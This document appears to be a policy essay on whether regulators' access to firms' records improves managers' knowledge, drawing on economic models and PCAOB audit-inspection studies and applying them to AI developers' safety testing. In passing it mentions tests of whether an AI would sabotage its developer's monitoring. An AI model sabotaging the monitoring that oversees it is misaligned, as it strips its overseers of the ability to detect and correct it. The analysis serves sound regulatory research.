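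Inspectors may also ask questions that nobody inside has asked. Colleagues who built a test together tend to share its assumptions. Someone who has seen how other developers work might ask why the model can never search the web during the test, and may find that nobody had thought to allow it. This depends heavily on who the inspector is, because an official working from a checklist will mostly repeat questions the compliance department has already asked.

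Sometimes an employee knows about a problem but the company's leaders never hear of it. An engineer's concern may pass through several managers, each with a launch date to meet and a reason to understate the problem. An inspector who can report directly to the board bypasses these managers, as an internal auditor would, and managers who know this gain little by understating the problem.

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) also argues that employees have more reason to believe a company's promise to monitor them if the law makes the company liable for failing to do so. Without that liability, they may doubt the promise, because monitoring is expensive and they can't see whether it happens. A broker may know that the firm records phone calls and still doubt that anyone listens to them. Similarly, an inspector who checks whether anyone reads an AI company's logs could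 give its engineers a reason to believe they are being monitored.

All of this assumes that people in a company know different things. The models that predict a loss mostly treat the company instead as a single decision-maker who knows everything the firm knows and chooses how much to find out.

### Fines and the odds of paying them

In the standard theory of deterrence, a penalty is a cost that the firm pays with some probability. A 25% chance of a $40 million fine is an expected cost of $10 million. If a firm's misconduct does $10 million of harm to other people, that fine makes the firm take the harm as seriously as a loss of its own. In general, the fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection.

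In theory, a government could inspect almost nobody and rely on enormous fines, but only if offenders could pay them, and an AI catastrophe could easily do more damage than the developer is worth. Arlen and Kraakman also cite evidence that a likely small fine deters people more than an unlikely large one, even when the expected cost is the same. Both points favour raising the odds of detection, which inspection does.

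*Battle for our Souls* (2023) draws on psychological evidence that people care about others and respond to social condemnation as well as fines. It still concludes that liability must remove the expected profit from misconduct and induce companies to detect it, report it and cooperate. Inducing companies to look for their own misconduct is hard because they create much of the evidence that can be used against them.

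Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, identified this problem under strict liability, where a company pays for its employees' wrongdoing however careful it was. Monitoring lowers the company's expected fines by deterring some wrongdoing, but it also raises them by helping the government discover the rest, for instance when the government demands the monitoring records.

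In Arlen and Kraakman's example, five employees break the law without monitoring and the government catches each with probability 1/5, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three break the law, but the government catches each with probability 1/2, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines. Monitoring prevents two offences but leaves the company worse off, even before it pays for the monitoring, and doubling the fine doubles the difference in expected fines.

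If monitoring works better, a large enough fine can make it worthwhile for the company. In a variation on the example, monitoring cuts the number of offenders from five to two, and the government catches each of those two with probability 1/3. The expected number of fines falls from one to two-thirds. Monitoring therefore prevents three offences but saves the company only a third of a fine on average, so the company will still tend to do too little of it.

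Arlen and Kraakman's solution is a mixed system in which penalties are high but fall for companies that monitor properly, investigate and report. Even a company that did all three would pay something, so that it still had a reason to prevent harm.

They think plain strict liability works well for precautions that don't expose past wrongdoing, such as locks, staff screening and better pay policies. At an AI developer, this group would include limits on what a model can access but not logs of what it did. A law that simply made developers pay for every harmful incident might therefore lead them to tighten access limits and log less.

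Raising the penalty won't necessarily help. Hamdani and Klement argue that harsh penalties on a whole professional firm, like those that destroyed the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, might discourage monitoring within such firms.

### What a test is worth if the firm must reveal the result

A separate line of research studies what happens when sellers have to tell customers what they know. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that, paradoxically, a seller will test and disclose unless disclosure is mandatory.

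The reasoning depends on testing being free. If disclosure is voluntary, customers assume that a silent seller has tested the product and is hiding a bad result. Sellers with anything better than the worst result therefore disclose it, until silence is as damaging as the worst result. If disclosure is mandatory, customers can accept that a silent seller hasn't tested, so some sellers will choose not to test.

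Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, assume that testing is costly and that the cost varies between firms. Customers can no longer be sure why a firm is silent, because it may have found the test too expensive. A firm with a bad result can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one that never tested.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the decision to test. Suppose a firm earns 25 if customers know its product is harmless, 9 if they know it is harmful, and 16 if they know only that the two are equally likely. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests earns 25 or 9, an average of 17. It would earn 16 without testing, so the test is worth 1. Under voluntary disclosure, customers are somewhat suspicious of silence, and a silent firm earns, say, 12. A firm that tests can disclose a good result and withhold a bad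 one, so it earns 25 or 12, an average of 18.5. That is 6.5 more than it would earn without testing. If the test costs 3, the firm will run it only if disclosure is voluntary.

Polinsky and Shavell find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives customers the bad results that firms would otherwise hide, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to test more, so they have more good results to announce. If the government could perfectly control how much firms test, mandatory disclosure would clearly be better, because firms could not respond by testing less.

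Real testing rules fall well short of that. When Polinsky and Shavell wrote, American bicycle makers had to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and did not have to test the brake cables' durability.

In both models, the firm fears losing customers. A confidential inspection would not drive customers away unless the findings leaked. But a regulator who reads a bad result may be able to forbid the release, which could cost the firm more than a few lost sales.

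### When the reader can say no

*Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2016) studies this situation in banking. A bank builds risk models, which estimate how its investments might turn out, and a regulator uses whatever models it sees to decide whether to allow an investment. Because the bank's lenders bear part of the loss if the investment fails, the shareholders favour some risks that are bad overall.

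In their example, the world is in one of four equally likely states. The gains from investing are:

| State | Gain to everyone | Gain to shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.8 | −0.17 |
| B | −0.2 | 0.22 |
| C | −0.2 | −0.08 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The bank can build a detailed model that identifies the state, or a crude one that shows only whether the state is A. If the regulator sees a detailed model, it allows the investment only in D, and shareholders expect to gain 0.6 / 4 = 0.15. If the bank has only the crude model, the regulator allows the investment in B, C and D, because the average gain across them is positive, and shareholders expect to gain (0.22 − 0.08 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.185. A bank that expects monitoring therefore builds the crude model and sometimes makes an investment that is bad even for its own shareholders.

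If the regulator promises not to look for a second model, the bank builds both, shows the regulator the crude one and uses the detailed one to avoid investing in C. The expected gain to everyone rises from 0.05 to 0.10 because the bank's managers know more and make a better decision, even though the regulator knows no more than before.

This example could easily mislead, because a modest change in the bank's debt reverses the result. If the bank owes 0.8 instead of 1, shareholders bear more of the losses and want better information. The bank then builds the detailed model even when the regulator will see it, and the expected gain to everyone is 0.15, the best possible outcome. Leitner and Yilmaz find that full monitoring is best when the bank gains either a great deal or very little from knowing more, and that lighter monitoring makes sense only in between. A bank that gains a great deal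 will investigate even under full monitoring. One that gains very little would investigate only if the regulator hardly ever looked, and the regulator would then learn almost nothing.

They also discuss penalties, but don't analyze them formally. A penalty for every failed project encourages the bank to learn more, but may also deter it from some good projects. A penalty only for projects the bank knew were bad can make it learn less, because its own models would be evidence of what it knew. This is a problem for the view, held by most people, that a company deserves more punishment for ignoring a warning than for never having had one.

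The argument holds only if the regulator can commit to how often it inspects but cannot commit to ignoring what it finds. It also requires that firms might keep one set of estimates for themselves and another for the regulator, and there is some evidence that banks do. Leitner and Yilmaz cite a study of German banks by Behn, Haselmann and Vig, which compared loans whose capital requirements depended on the banks' own models with loans still under the older rules. The banks estimated a lower risk of default on the model-based loans, yet charged higher interest on them and saw more of them default.

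### A worked example

Suppose a test costs a developer 1 and has a 0.2 probability of finding a serious flaw. The test also brings 1.5 in other benefits, such as information that helps improve the product. An unfixed flaw costs the developer 5, whether or not the developer knows about it, and a fix costs 8. The flaw may cost the public far more than 5, so a regulator would want the developer to fix it.

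If the firm doesn't test, its expected result is −(0.2 × 5) = −1.0. If it tests and ignores any flaw, the expected result is 1.5 − 1 − (0.2 × 5) = −0.5. If it tests and fixes any flaw, the expected result is 1.5 − 1 − (0.2 × 8) = −1.1. When nobody reads its records, the firm therefore tests and ignores any flaw it finds, because that option has the smallest expected loss.

Now suppose a regulator reads the records and fines the firm 20 for any recorded flaw it has left unfixed. The table shows how the firm's choice depends on the probability that it pays the fine.

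| Rule | Don't test | Test and ignore | Test and fix | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the records | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.1 | Test and ignore |
| Fine of 20 for an unfixed flaw, probability 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −1.1 | Test and ignore |
| Same fine, probability 0.5 | −1.0 | −2.5 | −1.1 | Don't test |
| Same, plus a fine of 1 for not testing, probability 0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −1.1 | Test and fix |

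Weak enforcement raises the firm's expected costs without changing what it does. Strong enforcement makes ignoring a known flaw too expensive, so a firm that tested would have to fix what it found. Not testing costs slightly less than testing and fixing, so the firm stops testing. The flaw is as likely as before to reach the public, but managers no longer know about it. The regulator's statistics would still look excellent because the firm's files would contain no unfixed flaws.

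A small fine for not testing reverses the result. The expected fine only has to exceed the gap of 0.1 between skipping the test and testing and fixing, so at a probability of 0.5 any fine above 0.2 would be enough.

If the only fine is on findings, the firm stops testing once the probability of paying it passes 12.5%. If a fine of 1 for not testing also applies with the same probability, the firm always tests, and it fixes what it finds once the probability passes 15%. Enforcing against findings alone can therefore reduce what managers know, while adding a duty to test can lead the firm to find and fix problems.

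Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, analyse the same incentives, to test and to comply, in firms that check their own compliance with pollution rules. They show that the conventional remedies are inadequate and propose making fines depend on how hard the firm investigated. The fine for not testing is a crude version of their proposal.

Another approach is to stop regulators from using a firm's findings against it. Arlen and Kraakman report that by the end of 1996, at least 18 American states gave companies' environmental audits some form of legal privilege. In the example, a complete privilege would return the firm to the first row of the table, where managers know about the flaw but don't fix it. Knowing about the flaw is better than not knowing if they later find a cheaper fix, but it does little for the public until then.

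A duty to test works only if the test can find flaws. Suppose the firm designs a test that still costs 1 and brings 1.5 in other benefits but cannot find the flaw. The firm's result is −0.5, much better than the −1.1 from testing properly and fixing the flaw, and it still has a test report on file.

Firms may drift in this direction without being cynical. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) find in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* that when sellers choose what information a test provides, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. A higher standard for certification can help. Courts may not help much, since they and government agencies typically ask whether a company had compliance structures "ostensibly designed" to detect misconduct (*Organizational Misconduct*).

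The firm could also test properly but not record the results. Its managers would then know about the flaw but the inspector wouldn't, so records could get worse even as managers became better informed. Self-reporting programmes in other industries offer some evidence on how often staff do this.

### Do AI developers fit the models?

The example depends heavily on the assumption that other benefits are 1.5. If they were above 1.6, the firm would do better by testing and fixing than by not testing, so it would test and fix under strong enforcement even without a duty to test. If they were below 1, the firm wouldn't test even if nobody read its records, so inspection could hardly discourage testing. Inspection stops the firm from testing only when other benefits are between 1 and 1.6. Similarly, Leitner and Yilmaz find that strict monitoring backfires only for banks with a moderate interest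 in knowing more.

Many AI tests probably lie above that range. A developer has to measure how well its model writes code to sell it, and the same work reveals a good deal about whether the model can hack. Customers also give developers a reason to look for ordinary errors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents an economic model in which businesses that use AI bear some of the costs of unsafe systems, so a developer can charge them more for a safer one. But that economic model covers lower-impact errors, and customers are unlikely to pay much extra to learn whether an AI would sabotage its developer's monitoring. Inspection therefore seems most likely to discourage tests of that kind.

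The models also assume that a firm cares only about profit. Many safety researchers at AI companies took the job because they worry about catastrophes, and they will want to run tests that a profit-maximising firm would skip. This makes them different from a bank's risk department, but the difference may be fragile because they need computing time and somebody else approves the budget.

A developer will find it harder to stay ignorant of a model's problems once the model is public, because outsiders will test it too. Leitner and Yilmaz find that a bank produces more information when public risk models are more precise, which suggests that good government tests could make developers test more. Outsiders can't test models used only inside the company, but software records much of what those models do, so the company would have to leave the logs unsearched to stay ignorant. If an AI system searches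 the logs, the company could stay ignorant by never asking it about a particular kind of incident.

A lawsuit can already expose a developer's files, so a bad finding can hurt the company even without inspection. Because inspection would only add to that risk, it may change behaviour less than the models suggest.

The threat also depends on what the reader of the records can do. The EU's AI Office can order a company to withdraw a model, so a developer has some reason to fear what the office might read. METR's staff at Anthropic can embarrass the company but can't stop a release, so they should discourage testing less, but they also have less power to make managers fix what they find.

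American fines look too small to do much to make developers fix flaws or to discourage them from testing. Delaying a major model for two months would presumably cost a large developer far more than California's maximum penalty. In the example, a developer facing such a fine would keep testing and keep ignoring flaws that are expensive to fix. The European maximum is large enough to force some fixes, so it might also be the first to make developers careful about what they test.

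California already imposes a partial duty to test, since a large developer that promises a test in its safety framework must run it. But the developer decides what to promise, and the easiest way to comply is to promise fewer tests or describe them vaguely. The verifiers in the proposed FRONTIER Act would be a better check, because they could also fault a developer for promising too little.

Someone still has to define a good test. Arlen and Kraakman expect courts to judge lasting equipment, such as a video camera, more easily than human effort. Much AI testing is human effort, and its quality depends on how hard and how cleverly people try to make the model misbehave. A regulator could require a fixed test instead, but it would become outdated quickly and companies could prepare for it. Arlen and Kraakman think that even a badly specified duty to monitor will induce some monitoring, whereas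 strict liability may induce none. This seems right for AI too, as long as nobody treats a completed test as proof that the model is safe.

Fixed tests with a pass mark create another problem. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that a company with a non-compliant model may take the test in the hope of passing by luck. This is worthwhile if the probability of a false pass, multiplied by the value of the market, is at least the cost of entry. With a 5% chance of a false pass and a market worth $1 billion, it is worth paying up to $50 million to try. Access to the company's records would help because an inspector could see whether its own tests had shown that the model was non-compliant.

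The duty also has to fall on a company that can act on the result. In the model presented in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), weak safety rules can reduce safety if they apply only to the firms that adapt general-purpose AI for particular uses. Stronger rules on the right firms can improve both safety and performance in the same model.

The assumption that fits AI developers worst may be that a firm's managers know everything its staff know. Bad news can fail to reach senior managers, so inspection could reduce the number of tests and still leave them better informed if a larger share of the findings reached them. Suppose a developer runs 100 tests a year and finds ten serious flaws, and senior managers learn of four. After inspections begin, it runs only 80 tests and finds eight flaws, but senior managers learn of 70% of them, or between five and six.

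That calculation assumes the company dropped its tests at random. The theory suggests it would drop the ones whose results it least wanted on file. If those 20 tests would have found six of the ten flaws, the remaining tests would find only four, and senior managers would hear about roughly three, fewer than before inspections began.

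## Audit inspections: what changed when a US regulator gained access to auditors' files

In *Does audit regulation improve the underlying information used by managers?*, Christensen, Lei and colleagues (2023) found that managers predicted their own companies' earnings more accurately after the PCAOB, the US audit inspector, gained access to the companies' auditors in other countries. This is the closest thing to a measurement of what managers learn from inspection.

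This is a single result, and the researchers have changed their explanation of it. Other studies of the same inspections help us judge it because they cover what auditors did differently and how investors and companies responded.

### How an inspection works

Before the PCAOB existed, American auditors reviewed one another. The profession paid for these peer reviews, and even the largest firms faced one only every three years. After Enron and other accounting scandals, Congress created the PCAOB through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It is a quasi-public body that gets most of its money from listed companies and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. It inspects auditors with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones every three years (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015, *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*).

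Shroff (2015) describes a typical visit in *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*. The PCAOB tells the audit firm when it will come and asks for a list of its audits and the people who worked on them, along with details of its quality controls. At a small firm, the inspectors may review every audit of an SEC-registered company. At a large one, they choose audits by risk and concentrate on the most difficult parts, without repeating the audit. They read the working papers, which hold the evidence behind the auditor's opinion, and question the team that wrote them. They check whether the team followed the standards, how it handled errors in the client's accounts and whether it was independent of the client.

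The inspectors also examine how the firm pays, promotes and disciplines partners, which clients it accepts and how it finds out that an audit has gone wrong. In a similar inspection of an AI developer, inspectors would examine how staff ran a test and also whether people who delay a release still get promoted.

Inspection fieldwork at the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers) typically takes five to seven months. Inspectors discuss problems with the auditors on site, before the report comes out. Aobdia, an accounting researcher, notes that firms also get many chances during the inspection to supply missing information, which makes any remaining finding a better sign of a poor audit. If the firm's answer doesn't satisfy the inspectors, the problem goes into the public part of the report, without the client's name. The auditor must then do the missing work and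 change how it conducts later audits.

The PCAOB keeps criticism of a firm's quality controls confidential if the firm deals with it within 12 months, and otherwise publishes it. All of the Big Four received such criticism in their first, limited inspections in 2003.

This is a sensible answer to the theoretical worry that firms will avoid looking for their own problems. A firm loses little by letting an inspector see a weakness it is willing to fix. Skipping work is also risky, because the public findings typically concern auditors who gathered too little evidence to support an opinion. The PCAOB therefore penalises missing tests, as did the small fine that reversed the result in the worked example above.

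### Why access came at different times

The PCAOB has authority over any auditor of an SEC-registered company, in any country. It began inspecting abroad in 2005, starting with KPMG's Canadian firm in April. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *PCAOB International Inspections*, legal conflicts and concerns about sovereignty kept inspectors out of China and certain European countries. At the end of 2012, the PCAOB still could not inspect some of the 911 foreign audit firms on its register. It had signed an agreement with Australia in July 2007, and between January 2011 and November 2017 it announced 16 agreements with foreign regulators that had previously barred its inspectors.

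These disputes, though a nuisance for the PCAOB, gave researchers a useful comparison. Two foreign companies may both have shares on the New York Stock Exchange and follow the same US rules, while the PCAOB can inspect only one company's auditor, usually for reasons that have more to do with diplomacy than with either company. Comparisons within the US are harder because every listed company's auditor came under the PCAOB, and inspections began at about the same time as other parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

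Once a government signs an agreement giving the US regulator access, auditors in that country know that inspectors could come, and they may start improving their files before any inspection takes place. Studies that date the change from the start of access therefore measure the effect of the threat of inspection as well as the effect of actual inspections.

### What auditors did differently

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors of SEC-registered foreign companies in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with those in countries that did not. Auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern opinions, which warn that a client may not survive. They also reported more material weaknesses, meaning flaws in a client's controls that could let a serious error into its accounts. Their clients made less use of accounting choices to make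 profits look better or smoother, a practice called earnings management. Lamoreaux found no observable difference between the two groups before the PCAOB began its inspections. The improvement also appeared in countries that already had their own audit regulator, which suggests that PCAOB inspections added to the effect of domestic oversight.

More warnings could be a bad sign, as could more logged incidents at an AI company. Clients might have become weaker, or auditors might have started warning about sound companies to protect themselves. The fall in earnings management makes both explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

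*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) provides a better test. American companies with more than $75 million of publicly traded shares must have an auditor examine their internal controls, the procedures for keeping errors out of the accounts. Between 2005 and 2009, auditors found fault with these controls less and less often, and they gave more clean opinions to companies that had materially misstated their accounts and should have received adverse ones. In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to examine these audits more closely.

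DeFond and Lennox compared audit firms and years in which inspectors found higher and lower rates of deficient control audits. When the rate was higher, the audit firm responded by issuing more adverse opinions on its clients' controls. It also issued more of them to clients whose accounts contained misstatements, so at least some of the extra adverse opinions were correct. Audit fees also rose, which suggests that the auditors were doing more work.

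This finding bears on what managers know, because a company's managers and board learn from an adverse opinion that the systems producing their figures are unreliable. They then have a strong reason to repair those systems.

Auditors had reasons to resist. An adverse opinion makes a client more likely to dismiss its auditor. Audit professionals have also told researchers that many of the PCAOB's findings are mere differences of professional judgement, and have questioned whether inspectors have the expertise to spot the deficiencies that matter. The PCAOB replies that it reports only failures to obtain enough evidence. DeFond and Lennox think auditors comply because the PCAOB can impose tough penalties and a critical report damages their careers.

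Gipper and colleagues also see the PCAOB mainly as an enforcer. They think auditors probably already knew how to do better audits, but the changes were costly and clients might not have paid for them. If so, inspectors mainly made auditors apply what they already knew, and inspections without penalties would have achieved much less.

The wider evidence is mixed. DeFond and Lennox say that earlier academic work found little evidence that inspections improved audits in the US. Shroff adds that several of the favourable results apply only to small audit firms, although large ones audit the vast majority of public companies. Critics have long complained that inspections increase documentation and workload without improving audits. An AI regulator's inspections could easily have the same effect, with developers keeping complete files on poor tests.

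Improvements in audit work may also be temporary. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* studied inspections that audit firms carry out on their own teams. Teams facing an inspection put in extra effort, which made a good rating more likely. After a good rating, they returned to their earlier level of effort. After a bad one, they worked harder on the client's later audits, which improved the client's financial reporting where the PCAOB had not found the firm's inspection programme deficient. The last result is a reason to have someone outside check the internal auditors, including an AI developer's audit team.

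Auditors can also put their effort into satisfying inspectors instead of reducing the risk that a client's accounts are wrong. Christensen, Newton and Wilkins (2024), in *Costs and Benefits of a Risk-Based PCAOB Inspection Regime*, found that auditors respond to the risk of inspection separately from the risk of errors in the accounts. They see both potential benefits and potential costs in this. One obvious cost is that auditors who spend time perfecting a file that inspectors are likely to choose have less time for a client whose accounts are more likely to be wrong.

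Bank audits provide the most worrying example. Researchers reported in 2021 that banks' estimates of loan losses became more conservative and less accurate when inspectors found more faults with audits of their loan-loss allowances, the money set aside for loans that borrowers won't repay. An auditor is presumably less likely to get into trouble for letting a bank set aside too much than too little, but an exaggerated estimate gives the bank's managers a worse idea of how many loans will fail. An AI developer could similarly satisfy an inspector by rating every model as possibly dangerous, but its managers couldn't then use the ratings to tell which model to worry about.

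### What managers learned

Better audits might give managers better information, because the same systems often produce both the published accounts and the figures managers use for planning. If an auditor makes a company fix a warehouse system that counts returned goods as sales, both the next annual report and the chief executive's monthly sales figures will be more accurate. Earlier research cited in *Auditors as a Vector for Diffusing Forecasting Knowledge* suggests that managers with better internal figures make better forecasts.

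Christensen and colleagues relied on this last link when they used management forecasts to measure what managers know. They presented an early version of the study in January 2019 as *PCAOB International Inspection Access and Management Forecast Accuracy*. The study covered foreign companies listed in the US and used a difference-in-differences design based on the PCAOB gaining access to those companies' auditors. Forecast errors fell after access began.

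Forecast errors can shrink without managers knowing more. In a hypothetical example, a company's true profit is $1.90 a share, its managers forecast $2.00, and an accounting mistake reduces the published figure to $1.80. Correcting the mistake would cut the forecast error from $0.20 to $0.10 with no change in the forecast.

| What changes | Forecast | Published earnings | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
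| Nothing | $2.00 | $1.80 | $0.20 |
| Managers get better internal figures | $1.90 | $1.80 | $0.10 |
| The auditor catches the accounting mistake | $2.00 | $1.90 | $0.10 |
| Managers adjust the accounts to match the forecast | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0.00 |

Managers know more only if they get better internal figures. Catching the accounting mistake reduces the forecast error by the same amount but gives managers no new information before they make the forecast. Falsifying the accounts to match the forecast removes the error entirely.

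The researchers at first favoured the accounting explanation, concluding in 2019 that better audits had made earnings more reliable and forecasts more credible as a result. They found that forecasts improved more at companies whose discretionary accruals fell more. Accruals are the parts of profit that have not yet become cash, such as unpaid customer bills. Discretionary accruals are the portion that the company's business doesn't seem to explain, which accounting researchers treat as a sign of manipulation or poor estimates.

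By 2022, Christensen and colleagues attributed the gain mainly to better information inside the company. They report several additional analyses supporting this, and find that the effect is in addition to any improvement in external reporting. In 2020, they had also found that forecasts improved more in countries with stronger legal institutions, which is relevant to whether the benefit depends on enforcement.

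The two explanations are compatible, since repairing a company's systems could improve both its accounts and its managers' information. But the researchers changed their explanation between versions of the study, while every version found that forecasts became more accurate. External reporting quality is also hard to measure, so controlling for it may remove only part of its effect. It therefore seems reasonable to be fairly confident that forecasts improved, but less confident about why.

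Manipulation is the easiest alternative to dismiss. If a stricter auditor stops managers from adjusting the accounts to fit their forecasts, forecast errors should grow. Chi and Ziebart (2017), in *Audit quality and attributes of management earnings forecasts*, suggest that higher-quality audits may lead managers to issue forecasts that have larger errors and may be biased. Lamoreaux found that access reduced earnings management, yet forecasts became more accurate. Managers' knowledge may therefore have improved by more than the fall in errors suggests, unless more reliable accounts explain the whole gain.

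Managers could also have learned forecasting skills from their auditors. *Auditors as a Vector for Diffusing Forecasting Knowledge* ranks audit offices by how accurately their clients forecast, and finds that companies forecast better when their auditor has more exposure to good forecasting. This also held for forecasts of revenue, which is harder to manipulate than profit. The benefit was greater where forecasting was more difficult and smaller at large companies, which have other sources of advice. It was not associated with audit quality, which suggests that auditors can improve clients' forecasting without auditing them better.

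If access led foreign audit firms to hire or train better people, their clients' managers might have learned from those auditors rather than from better records. An embedded evaluator at an AI company could have the same effect, for instance by informally showing staff a better way to elicit a model's abilities.

### Reasons to doubt the forecast result

Managers publish these forecasts voluntarily, and auditors don't approve them. If managers who forecast badly stop publishing, average accuracy will improve even though no one has become better at forecasting. For example, if five companies have forecast errors of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 20%, the average error is 8%, but it falls to 5% if the worst forecaster stops publishing. Following the same companies over time solves part of this problem, but a company may still publish a forecast only in years when its managers feel sure of it.

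Gipper and colleagues found no significant change in whether companies gave investors earnings guidance after PCAOB inspections began in the US, which is somewhat reassuring. But the companies they studied were mostly American, and the study covered a period before most of the agreements with foreign regulators.

Managers may also forecast more carefully when they expect a stricter auditor to check the final result, because reliable accounts make a careless or dishonest forecast easier to expose. In that case, inspection makes managers work harder rather than giving them more information. A regulator might not mind, since managers who work harder on a forecast will probably learn more. But they could stop making the effort as soon as the auditor became less strict.

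Countries that admit inspectors may differ from those that refuse. A government that signs an agreement with the PCAOB may also be tightening its own financial rules, which could improve forecasts on its own. In addition, sixteen agreements date from 2011 to 2017, after the financial crisis, when profits in many countries were probably becoming easier to predict. A comparison with companies in other countries removes this effect only if the recovery was similar there. Lamoreaux's finding that auditors in the two groups looked alike beforehand is only slightly reassuring, because it concerns audit quality rather than forecast accuracy.

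Access to an auditor's files is also very different from access to an AI developer's. The PCAOB sees a company only through its auditor, much as officials under the FRONTIER Act would see a developer through its verifier. The EU's AI Office can go to the developer directly, which removes a step where information could get lost. But an auditor returns every year and has to sign an opinion on the accounts, so it may be better placed than a visiting official to make a company fix its systems. It isn't clear which arrangement managers would learn more from.

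Managers of listed companies also have strong reasons to use what they learn. *Auditors as a Vector for Diffusing Forecasting Knowledge* cites evidence that forecasting accuracy affects executives' pay, reputations and job security. An AI executive who privately expects a monitoring system to catch 90% of attacks, when it actually catches 60%, may never find out and may face no consequences for the mistake. Better records would probably help that executive less than they would help a manager of a listed company.

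### Whether anyone acted on better accounts

Inspections can influence a company's decisions through outsiders, such as investors, as well as through what its managers know. Gipper and colleagues examined whether investors came to trust reported earnings more. A company's share price usually rises when it earns more than analysts expected, and should rise further if investors trust the figure. The researchers measured price movements over the three days around each annual earnings announcement, before and after inspections began in 2003 and 2004. They compared 4,289 companies with US auditors against 579 US-listed foreign companies whose auditors the PCAOB was not yet inspecting.

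Before the inspections, a 1% earnings surprise moved the share prices of US-audited companies by about 3.7%. Afterwards it moved them by about 4.4%, an increase of roughly 19.5% on the most conservative estimate. The effect was weak after the limited inspections of 2003 and clearer after the first full ones. The US-audited companies and the comparison group had followed similar trends before the inspections.

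Gipper and colleagues made a second comparison that included no foreign companies. The PCAOB phased in inspections of small audit firms over three years, which let them compare clients of firms it had already inspected with clients of firms still waiting. In this comparison, the price response rose by about 28%. This estimate is less secure because it rests on 1,338 annual observations and was no longer statistically significant when the analysis allowed for permanent differences between companies.

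Other parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, especially the new audits of internal controls, could also have caused the increase, but it was at least as large among smaller companies that were exempt from those audits. It was also no larger among former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, although these companies had the most reason to reassure investors. Trading volume around the filing of annual reports also rose, by 14.6% relative to its normal pattern. The study provides fairly convincing evidence that investors trusted the numbers more under the new system, but it can't separate the effect of inspections from that of the penalties and new auditing standards that came with them. It provides little evidence about managers, who had already seen the numbers.

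Greater trust in a company's accounts can help it raise money and invest. *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Shroff, 2019) found that when an auditor received an inspection report with no deficiencies, its clients outside the US raised additional external capital equal to 1.4% of their assets and increased investment by 0.5% of assets. The effects were larger at companies that had trouble raising money, and in countries with no audit regulator or one that did not conduct inspections. Loan contracts also included more financial covenants, which are conditions tied to a borrower's finances and are of little use to lenders who don't trust the figures.

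To separate better accounts from better publicity, Shroff's 2015 draft studied foreign companies that had no duties to the SEC but shared an auditor with a company that did. The PCAOB had no authority over these companies, but inspecting their auditor could still improve their audits. The comparison companies were in the same countries but had auditors not subject to PCAOB inspection, so national differences are less of a problem than in the forecast study. A later version covered 35 countries, according to the magazine CFO.

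The inspection reports in Shroff's draft came out an average of 863 days after the inspection, so a company could have better accounts for more than two years before investors knew that anyone had inspected its auditor. During that time its accruals became more reliable, but Shroff found no significant change in its debt or investment. Long-term debt rose by 11.5% and investment by 10.9% only after the report became public. The published paper has superseded those two figures, but the order of events is still informative.

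This result is some evidence against the idea that inspection improves decisions by informing managers. If better accounts had shown managers good investments they were missing, some companies should have invested more while inspection findings were confidential. Instead, they seem to have waited until lenders and shareholders were willing to provide the money. Shroff acknowledges that the test may not have been powerful enough to detect an earlier effect. Building a factory also depends on outside finance in a way that postponing a model's release does not. Even so, an AI regulator that kept its findings confidential could improve a developer's records for years without changing the developer's decisions.

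Inspections seem to have changed at least one internal decision, how boards set executives' pay. *The Spillover of U.S. Regulatory Oversight to Foreign Markets* (He, Su and colleagues, 2025) studied foreign companies that were not listed in the US but had auditors whom the PCAOB inspected. After the release of the first inspection reports, executives' cash pay followed earnings more closely. Presumably boards were more willing to base pay on figures they trusted. An AI company's board might likewise hesitate to base bonuses on internal safety results until someone independent had checked them. But the change in pay came after publication too, so we can't infer from it what a confidential inspection would have done.

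### The PCAOB in 2026

The PCAOB still inspects the large audit firms, but its latest results are hard to interpret. On 13 August 2026 it issued reports on the six largest. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calls the improvement in the Big Four's results astonishing. Those four firms audit companies that make up about 80% of US stock market value. The post asks whether the auditors have dramatically improved or an aggressively deregulatory SEC has reined in the PCAOB. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the PCAOB's internal processes are not public.

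An inspector who picks easier audits or accepts thinner explanations will report fewer deficiencies even if the auditors have changed nothing. *Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process* raises doubts about how the PCAOB picks audits. It uses public data to infer which companies' audits were inspected, and the choices appear to depend too much on conspicuous events that already suggest a poor audit, such as a correction to past accounts or the departure of a finance chief. The inferred inspections were not associated with later corrections, although the PCAOB's broader monitoring, measured by how intensively it searched for information on a company, modestly predicted them.

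Assessments of the PCAOB's earlier years were more favourable. Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly*, which describes Aobdia's research about 15 years after the PCAOB's creation, recommends the board as a useful example for regulating other industries. Most of the favourable studies cover the period when inspections were new and auditors had good reason to take them seriously.

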